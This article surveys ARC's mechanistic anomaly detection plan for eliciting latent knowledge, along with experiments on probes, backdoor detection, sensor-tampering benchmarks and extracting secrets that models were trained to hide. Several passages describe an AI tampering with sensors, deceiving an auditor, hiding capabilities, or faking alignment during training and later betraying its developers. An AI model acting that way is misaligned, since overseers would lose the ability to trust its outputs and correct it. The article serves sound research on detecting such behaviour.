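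For example, suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris." People assume that he learned this and remembers it. If a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer, then "he learned it in school" is the wrong explanation. But suppose Alice asks for a random number between 1 and 10 and Bob says "7." People can explain this only as randomness, so "randomness" is still an acceptable answer even if hidden machines pushed him toward 7. Narrow elicitation can therefore miss manipulation that works through things people treat as noise, and ARC hoped to deal with that separately.

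Christiano (2022) wrote in the comments under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that the new method was quite similar to this appendix. Over the year between them, ARC had developed a clearer idea of what a reason could be and how to check whether one applied to a particular case. ARC had first tried simple penalties that did not require solving philosophical problems, but had now "given up on the easy outs."

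### Testing for the normal reason

The method starts with trusted data, which are situations where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and people are confident that it does. The predictor often forecasts this appearance, a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and the image barely changes from one frame to the next.

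One explanation for why the network forecasts an image of a diamond is that training rewarded accurate forecasts and real diamonds look like that. Christiano called this the teleological explanation and set it aside. After training, the network's forecasts depend only on its weights and inputs, so there should also be a mechanistic explanation that refers only to those. In a simple predictor, the mechanistic explanation might be that objects persist and one of them is a diamond. In a predictor that simulates physics, it might involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

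The method then has three steps:

1. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted data.
2. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, test whether π accounts for that forecast too.
3. If it does not, treat the plan as possible tampering.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the forecast looks the same as usual. The explanation π relies on the diamond's atoms staying in place, so that each frame captures the same reflection. In the predictor's computation, however, the atoms have moved, and the picture stays the same because the robber's copy reflects light in the same way. If the robber puts up a screen instead, π fails because light from the diamond no longer reaches the camera. Christiano extended the argument to a replica that is correct down to the last atom. A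 diamond's atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here a very large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

In general terms, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks in the forecast, and let D be the trusted data. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of

f(x*) − (average of f over D)

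comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, so it could pass a strange plan that keeps the diamond in place in the usual way and flag a plan that looks routine.

### When there are several reasons

A real network would probably forecast a safe diamond for many reasons. Even if the trusted data contain no tampering, the network may assign tampering a small probability. A complete explanation of the forecast would then include tampering as a minor part, and developers would not know which part that was.

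Christiano proposed testing every part of the explanation that could be the complete set of good reasons. In the simplest case there are N separate reasons, which produce a safe-looking diamond with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Developers choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the bad reasons' share of the total. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

(sum of p_k over S) ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

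The new input's score is the smallest fraction of the forecast that any plausibly good set explains. A low score means the diamond may look safe for a bad reason. The table gives an example with made-up shares and ε = 0.1%.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share on trusted data | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result if it is the only reason on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Passes |
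| The lock holds | 8% | No | Passes |
| A guard stops the robber | 1.91% | No | Passes |
| A barking dog scares the robber away | 0.04% | Yes | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged |

The test catches the tampering even though no one has identified it as the bad reason, but it also raises a false alarm about the dog. In Christiano's more extreme case, a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond looking safe and ε is one in a billion, so the test could flag any of them. He thought developers could manage such errors by preparing the trusted data more carefully, which would allow a smaller ε, or by asking the AI for a range of plans whose reasons resemble the normal mix.

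The test also depends on how an explanation divides into parts. Suppose the new input has a property that is rare in the trusted data. If the test could split "nobody tries to steal it" into cases with and without this property, it could leave out the rare cases and still explain nearly all the trusted data. The test would then flag every new input. Christiano wanted the choice of a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases. ARC hoped that the right formal definition of an explanation would guarantee this.

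### Comparison with interpretability

People don't have to understand the explanation, π, because a computer could check it even if it had billions of parts that meant nothing to a person. The Alignment Research Center wrote that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. But it also wrote that its plan "effectively requires interpretability progress," since both the plan and interpretability have to locate the part of a network that represents a belief. The plan's goal could even be more ambitious than interpretability's in one respect, since an explanation that seems right to a researcher might not be a valid formal argument.

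The method also seems to avoid ontology mismatch, because people specify a pattern in the video and supply trusted examples instead of translating the predictor's concept of a diamond. Christiano told commenters he was happy to assume that the model's concepts were "as mismatched and weird as possible," provided that they gave rise to the appearance of a stable diamond. The method answers a much narrower question than a reporter would, though. It can show that a forecast has an unusual cause, but not that the diamond is in a robber's bag. The normal reason the diamond appears in the video is also a whole chain of events, from the absence of robbers to the light entering the lens, while people care mainly about whether the diamond is safe. Finding that link brings back part of the problem of choosing among interpretations.

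Success should be easier to measure, and ARC proposed tests for it. In backdoor detection, an attacker trains a model to behave normally except on certain inputs, and a defender has to recognize those inputs when they arrive. The defender must choose a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. A more natural test uses a language model that writes that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04. The model may be treating the events as a minute apart, or treating the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A detector given many examples of one mechanism should flag the other. Christiano thought such tasks would also give interpretability researchers a way to measure progress. Existing models pose hard problems of this kind but not hard cases of ELK, so researchers could start testing detectors on language models. He accepted that success on these tests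 would not prove that a detector could recognize real tampering.

### Heuristic arguments

The method needs a precise definition of explanation because a computer has to find π and decide whether it covers a new case. A mathematical proof would be precise, but ARC did not expect to prove that a complex predictor's weights make diamonds persist. ARC later judged provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Running the model on many inputs shows how often it forecasts a safe diamond, but doesn't reveal a mechanism to compare with a new case. ARC wanted an argument that follows the steps of the computation, as a proof does, but can be revised.

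Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed to build such arguments on a default assumption. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Anyone can overturn this estimate by pointing out a connection between X and Y. The paper illustrates the idea with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near 10,000 has a chance of about 1/ln(10,000), or 0.109, of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 0.109² ≈ 0.012. That gives an estimate of about 1.2 pairs for the 100 values of x from 10,000 to 10,099.

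Someone may then notice that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes reduce the overall increase to about 30%, giving a final estimate of about 1.6 pairs. There are actually four, but the difference could easily be chance. Overlooking a connection can cause a much larger error. The same method gives a first estimate of 1.2 pairs for x and x + 1, but there are none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

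The same reasoning applies to the internal values of a network. For a small logic circuit with three inputs, Christiano and colleagues treated all the gates as independent and estimated that the output would be 1 with probability 30/64. The true probability is 2/8. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input, which a better argument would take into account.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) seeks a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. Among other properties, the program should accept proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give an estimate for a sum that equals the sum of its estimates for the terms. The paper does not find a program with all the properties it lists, and its best attempt for circuits often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

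Even a good estimator will sometimes do worse after seeing a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C can each be +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who deliberately selects misleading arguments can usually make an estimate worse in this way.

ARC showed how a heuristic argument could work as a detector in its Game of Life example with two sensors. Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps (0.1% × 0.1%). The observed frequency is 0.01%, which is 100 times as high. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel between them. Adding the argument that gliders sometimes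 form and reach both sensors without hitting anything raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the first estimate but less than half the observed frequency.

To classify a new case, a program checks whether the events described in the argument took place inside the model. If the five cells of a glider appeared and nothing disturbed them, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had another cause. The scientists don't need to know what a glider is. But this argument is only a few steps long, and ARC did not yet know how to make the same check for heuristic arguments in general.

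### The search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regarded finding explanations as the plan's main technical risk. Its hope of finding them during training depended on their size. If the explanation had no more parameters than the model, even a random search would find it at least as quickly as it found the model. The same would hold for a search that improves the model through small random changes only if each change to the model required an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thought this kind of argument could probably be extended to gradient descent.

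ARC raised the Game of Life as a counterexample. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation for some correlation might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that such a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears often when the model runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it. This argument works for gliders, which form at random, but less clearly for a mechanism that gradient descent built over a long training run and that a random search would never produce.

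ARC considered the objection that its plan hides all the difficulty of alignment in "finding explanations." It replied that a search with a precise goal is better than a problem nobody can define. Interpretability researchers could use that goal to measure their progress, even if no method met it for every possible network. This defense is reasonable, but a search can have a precise goal and still be too slow to be practical.

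### Telling two mechanisms apart

The method could also fail if two quite different mechanisms produced the same output and no efficient program could tell which one was at work. The closest example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Almost all other numbers fail for some values of a, but the rare Carmichael numbers pass for all of them. The smallest, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560.

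In the analogy, a number that passes the test corresponds to a diamond that looks safe, a prime to a diamond that is safe, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Most numbers that pass are prime. But if someone uses the test to search for a prime with a further property that few primes have, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, if thieves become so skilled that few plans protect the diamond, a search for plans that look safe will mostly find tampering.

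Mathematicians can separate the two cases. If n is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are those that themselves leave a remainder of 1 or −1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, but dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Rabin–Miller test uses this idea. However, mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they discovered the better tests in the 1970s, and ARC knew of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that forecasts the results of tampering without developers being able to find a program that recognizes tampering.

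In the comments, Christiano gave another example, an obfuscated circuit that outputs 1 if either condition A or condition B holds. An efficient program can undo the obfuscation and check which condition held, but that program is hard to find by studying the circuit. The example shows that an efficient program may be too hard to find even if one always exists.

ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient programs could not tell apart. Christiano still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim is very strong because it would apply to every possible circuit. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms."

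A counterexample would also be a problem for approaches other than anomaly detection. If no efficient program can tell a safe diamond from tampering, then gradient descent cannot find an honest reporter, even with perfect labels for every training case. A researcher who studies the network directly would have the same problem. ARC said that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, so the counterexample might not count as a failure of ELK, but the SmartVault would still lose the diamond.

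ARC described three alternatives in case mechanisms turn out to be indistinguishable:

- Developers could make the sensors so secure that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond.
- They could make it nearly impossible to fool the sensors by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes plans.
- They could define knowledge more precisely and monitor whether their AI systems understand what they are doing.

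ARC remained wary of relying on secure sensors, since a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could then be disastrous.

### New but harmless situations

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted data. When the first robber arrives, the SmartVault stops them with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. Christiano considered this problem much more serious than the occasional false alarm about a rare but familiar reason.

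The commenter Vaniver argued that this is the typical important case, because people will want AI systems to do new things, such as develop a safe cancer cure. On this view, a new cure cannot work for the normal reason because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for a different one. To use this distinction, the method would have to pick out the patient's health from the longer chain of causes.

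Christiano's tentative solution uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. It changes only which explanations the test considers. Each explanation must account for nearly all of the correlation between the two sensors on the trusted data, and for each sensor's normal reading on the new input. The test flags the plan if it finds such an explanation that does not account for the sensors' agreement on the new input.

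After a clever defense, no explanation should account for both the trusted data and the new readings without also accounting for the agreement between the sensors. Any explanation of the trusted data has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors look normal together. Any explanation of the new readings has to include the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe. Together, these two facts also explain why the sensors agree.

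Tampering is different because it affects each sensor directly. An explanation can include "the robber tampered with the camera" and "the robber tampered with the plate" but leave out that the same robber did both. It then explains each reading but not why they agree, so the test flags the plan. In effect, the method looks for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, which in the normal case is the safe diamond. Christiano thought this could work for simple heuristic arguments, but mostly put it aside until ARC had a better definition of explanation.

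A former ARC researcher later published a critique of this part of the agenda. In one example, a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the SmartVault shoots them down with its own. The researcher found it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defense and still exclude tampering. They suspected that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off false alarms, while colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish situations. The disagreement was hard to settle because ARC had neither a working algorithm nor a clear idea of what one would look like.

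The critique also describes a later proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. If the SmartVault carries out only half of an honest plan, a robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still show consistent pictures. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Developers could therefore have the predictor forecast the results of carrying out only parts of a plan, and reject the plan if any part leads to contradictory pictures.

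The former researcher called this clever but raised several objections. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets of actions, although an efficient search might not need to try them all. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and carrying out half of the hiring process would probably lead to either complete tampering or none. ARC hoped to handle this by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. But the explanation for an honest defense also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and it is unclear what the predictor would forecast without them. ARC had no solution to the final objection, which was that if a robber is attacking the cameras, half of an honest defense protects only half of them, and the pictures contradict each other.

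ARC often studied an easier version of the problem in which developers have a slow model they trust and want to replace it with a fast one. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. This makes the goal clear, but the former researcher doubted that it makes the detector easier to build. A chess network and a program that searches every continuation may usually choose the same move, but their internal steps may not correspond in any way that explains why.

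### Whether the normal explanation could cover a theft

Missing a theft is a worse failure for a detector than raising a false alarm, because catching thefts is its purpose. Ramana Kumar, who had won a retroactive ELK prize, raised the possibility of a missed theft in the comments. People expect the diamond to look safe because it is an object that stays where it is. The mechanistic explanation might instead refer to a group of circuits that only approximate object permanence on the trusted data. If the same circuits produced the safe-looking forecast during a theft, π would still apply and the detector would miss the theft.

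Christiano answered that the test checks every plausibly good part of the explanation and misses a theft only if all of them account for the forecast during the theft. He did not think this was possible, although he had no proof. He asked for a concrete example that specified what happened in the vault and which circuits produced the forecast in each case. Vikrant Varma suggested a model with an alien notion of object permanence that a robber could exploit. Christiano again asked how the model would implement it, and nobody in the discussion gave a worked example.

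Kumar also argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. In a counterexample, the predictor would have to know that the diamond was gone while the normal explanation still applied, which is contradictory if "knowing" just means that a different explanation applies. Christiano replied that researchers could look for cases where a model intuitively knows about a difference that no heuristic argument captures. Once they had an algorithm, they could also test it on backdoors and simulated tampering. These replies answer the objection for a finished method, but without a definition of explanation, a critic had little to test the claim against.

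Charlie Steiner asked whether a second AI would have to judge the first one's reasons, and then a third to judge the second's. Christiano replied that no second AI was involved. The detector searches for an explanation and then for a part of it that fails on the new input. A simple program can check the results of both searches, so the detector does not rely on another model's unverified judgment.

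Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only to avoid modification and later turns against its developers. Varma objected that the normal explanation would already include the deceptive reasoning. Christiano answered that such a model may decide on every input whether to tell the truth, but in training it always decides to do so. An explanation can therefore replace the decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the trusted data. This explanation fails on the first input where the model decides to lie, so the method flags that input.

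The former ARC researcher was not convinced. A model that always does whatever will gain it power in the long run has the same reason for betraying its developers as it had for behaving well. It may also have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, so the betrayal would not be completely new. Christiano's reply works if the explanation treats each decision as a separate part, but not if "does what gains power" counts as a single reason. More detailed explanations would also be more likely to flag harmless novelties, and nobody has shown that any level of detail would catch the betrayal without raising these false alarms.

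### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In a later overview, ARC said it still hoped that heuristic explanations would help with ELK and with keeping models aligned outside their training environment. By 2025, it was working toward a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than is possible with random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and recording the results. ARC called the belief behind this work the matching sampling principle, and reported its fastest progress since at least 2022.

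One reason for this goal is that sampling is poor at detecting rare events. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell whether a circuit outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ or 2⁻⁵¹², while a heuristic argument can often distinguish the two much faster. The goal also gives researchers a clear way to measure progress without defining a normal reason.

One of the main results is an algorithm ARC developed for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of connected neurons. It estimates a network's average output from its weights, for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, using less computation than sampling. Its accuracy guarantee is an average over possible weights, so it may not hold for a particular trained network. Anomaly detection concerns trained networks, which may contain structure that is very rare among networks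 with random weights.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced his return as executive director and described the plan as combining two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that explaining something a network does is not much harder than finding the network, which he thought less likely than not. The second bet concerns essentially the same search problem that ARC had identified as its main technical risk in 2022.

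ARC's 2026 plan is to explain how a model behaves in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to design a better training loss. Christiano still believed that explanations would make it possible to define a loss in terms of what causes an observed regularity, which is the idea behind the SmartVault method. But ARC had recently spent little time developing this idea because he expected finding explanations to be the main bottleneck. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

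## Experiments on language models

Researchers can test a method for eliciting knowledge only on facts they can check themselves. They take questions with known answers, withhold some of the answers from the method, and see whether it finds them. These experiments can show what a method learns when its training labels fit both the truth and something else, but not how it would perform on facts nobody can check.

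Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the method ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, so it has probably learned something negatively correlated with truth on those inputs.

Many of the studies use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the network. In ARC's worst case, the truth can be a more complicated function of the activations than a whole model of a person is. If a linear probe can recover the truth about a fact, the worst case does not apply to that fact in that model.

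### Tests from 2022 and 2023

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues published a version of the label-free method that Barnes had described earlier that year. Their probe reads the "yes" and "no" versions of a question and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

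The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a feature can meet the method's consistency conditions without representing knowledge. Any feature present in one text of each pair and absent from the other can satisfy them. When the researchers added a prominent distracting feature to the data, the method learned that feature instead of knowledge. They expected other consistency-based methods to have similar problems. These results support ARC's suspicion that consistency alone does not determine the truth.

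In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions that a model answered honestly could still identify the correct answer when the model answered wrongly. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, Bob's rule counts a city as being in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than 0.

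The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the labels matched both the correct answer and the model's output, much as ARC's two reporters agree on every training example. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about three-quarters of the gap between them. Burns's method closed 54% of the gap, but only 15% when it used all the unlabeled data, as its designers had intended.

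Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. In these models, this rule usually selected a layer where the probe followed the truth. The rule is similar to the ELK report's penalty on downstream variables.

### A diamond in a Python list

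In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a closer imitation of the SmartVault. Each example is a short program in which a Python list represents a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then run several lines of code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond." In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector's code has already overwritten the shine and description measurements.

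Running the program shows where the diamond is. The researchers fine-tuned a code model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.93 at predicting whether all three would look good. They then tried to tell real successes from fake ones without using true labels for any program that might involve tampering. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others, a tenth of which were fake successes.

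Four methods beat simple baselines, such as fine-tuning the model on the trusted programs alone, but none equaled a probe trained on the true labels. One of the four used examples of failed tampering. When the measurements disagree, something has usually interfered with them, so a probe can learn signs of interference from those cases and then detect them in cases where all the measurements look good. This doesn't help in ARC's worst case, which assumes that undetectable tampering may have nothing recognizably in common with the detectable kind.

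Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditor instead. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories and judged whether the profit was real. A probe trained on these judgments separated real from faked profits almost perfectly, using the activations of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. But probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5. A probe could easily read the truth from the activations, but training on the trusted stories produced probes that read a different feature. This result supports the part of ARC's argument about labels that does not require translation to be complicated.

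### Detecting unusual reasons

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new example were from the average, relative to their normal spread. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

A detector could have achieved that just by responding to the name Bob. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that had led the work on quirky models, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones in its *mad research update*. It tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in the trusted examples. With the model Mistral 7B, the best detector that saw only trusted data averaged 0.87, and the best one that could also use the unlabeled test examples averaged 0.94.

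Some detectors came closer to ARC's idea of a reason by using attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if the activation of one part of the network were replaced with, for instance, its average. Two examples with the same answer could then differ in which parts produced it. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

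In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of about the same size. The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models but much worse on most other tasks with Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The table gives AUROCs for four datasets.

| Dataset | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
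|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had not properly learned Bob's rules for some other datasets, so the detectors' low scores on those datasets are weak evidence about how well the detectors work. But Llama had learned the rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on both.

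ARC was most interested in cases where a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause. The closest match here is a question on which Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer. On these questions, the detector with the highest average scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. These scores are encouraging, but they may not be evidence that the detector recognized a different reason for the answer. The model has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like to choose a rule, and a detector could respond to that instead of to the reasoning that follows.

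The results depended heavily on how far apart the two kinds of example were in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² / total variance

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Detectors that seemed different also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. A developer could not calculate the separation in advance, because that requires examples of the anomaly.

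EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the results discouraging because a model could develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice and that these detectors would miss. The group gave the work a lower priority. None of its detectors used anything like ARC's explanation, π, and most only looked for statistical outliers. Their failures show that simple substitutes for an explanation are unreliable, but they don't show whether a real explanation would work.

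### Attributing an output to trusted data

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a more promising substitute. They ask how well trusted examples can account for the model's behavior on a new input. The method has three steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by changing its weights a little.
2. Record each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original network's answer to the new input as correct.
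3. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together across the copies.

If the same mechanism handles the trusted examples and the new input, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. In an invented example, a copy of the network that recognizes wings badly does worse on ordinary pictures of airplanes and on a new one. It does no worse on a picture that the network labels "airplane" only because an attacker has added a checkerboard pattern. The low correlation between the loss on the altered picture and the loss on the ordinary ones distinguishes it from a normal airplane picture, even though the label is the same.

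The researchers tested this on backdoors, where they knew the truth because they controlled the trigger. In language models, the method scored at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, significantly better than the baselines. On a standard set of image tests with seven attacks and four datasets, its average "defense effectiveness rating" was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on models in which an attacker had disguised the activations.

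These are the best results so far for ARC's idea of testing whether the normal reason applies. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' explanation is that a hidden backdoor must not disturb ordinary behavior, so it tends to depend on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted examples. Tampering in the SmartVault might not depend on such changes. The predictor could predict a thief's screen with the same knowledge of light and objects that it uses for an untouched diamond, and the losses might then move together.

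There was also preliminary evidence that the method detects images unlike those the network was trained for. This is useful against some failures, but in the SmartVault the method could also flag a clever new defense.

### Secrets that models were trained to keep

Other researchers have trained models to hide a fact and then compared ways of extracting it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used models that play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended this to three kinds of secret:

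- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "gold."
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction.
- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers knew each secret because they had trained the model to use it. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret. In the baseline trials, it received only one prompt and response. In other trials, it also received information from the activations. One source was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. Another was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into features that people can often recognize.

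On ordinary conversations, this information raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same tools generally did not help when applied to the original model, which had no secret. So the activations contained the secret in a form that simple tools could find.

Prompting still worked better than tools that read the model's activations. When the researchers asked about the secret directly, the most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this prompting, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The activation tools also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Most techniques did poorly on the Taboo word, although asking for it in another language helped.

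Cywiński and colleagues explained that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret might not appear in the activations at all. The SmartVault's predictor, however, has to compute what happens to the camera to predict the video. A refusal is therefore a harder case for reading activations than the one ARC described.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for the internal tools. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, much of the advantage disappeared. Other experiments on specially trained models may overstate the value of interpretability for the same reason.

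### Knowledge hidden by censorship

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues avoided this problem in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) by using models that already hid information. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. But they sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they know the facts.

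The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 topics. To establish the truth, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model check them. They kept only facts that appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers. They then compared ways of getting true answers from two Qwen3 models, using the models' ordinary censored answers as the baseline.

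Three techniques worked best: letting the model continue plain text without the usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. No technique eliminated false answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own responses detected false answers nearly as well as having an uncensored model judge them. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less computation.

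The choice of questions somewhat favors prompting, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Both this study and the one on trained secrets also concern facts that the model can already express in words, so a prompt only has to overcome its tendency to hide them. In ARC's problem, there may be no such tendency to overcome. If a predictor continues a document about the SmartVault after undetectable tampering, the most likely continuation may be that the diamond is safe, because that is what a person would write.

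### Reading which answer a model recognizes

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method that investigators use on suspects. An examiner presents a detail of the crime among several plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and compares its activations at the end of each option. From questions that the model has answered correctly, he calculates a direction

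w = average of (activations for the correct option − average activations for the other options)

For a new question, the option whose activations point furthest along w is the one the model "recognizes."

Dingeto tested eight models from five families. He first recorded which questions each model answered correctly without encouragement to hide the answer, then told it to contradict those answers. The method picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the model had not initially answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

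The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide a capability. For a model that needed a password to show the capability, a detector based on the method distinguished answers the model was hiding from answers it didn't know with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. On another model, the scores were 0.85 and 0.86. Combining the two detectors raised the scores to 0.93 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, so the activations added information on both models.

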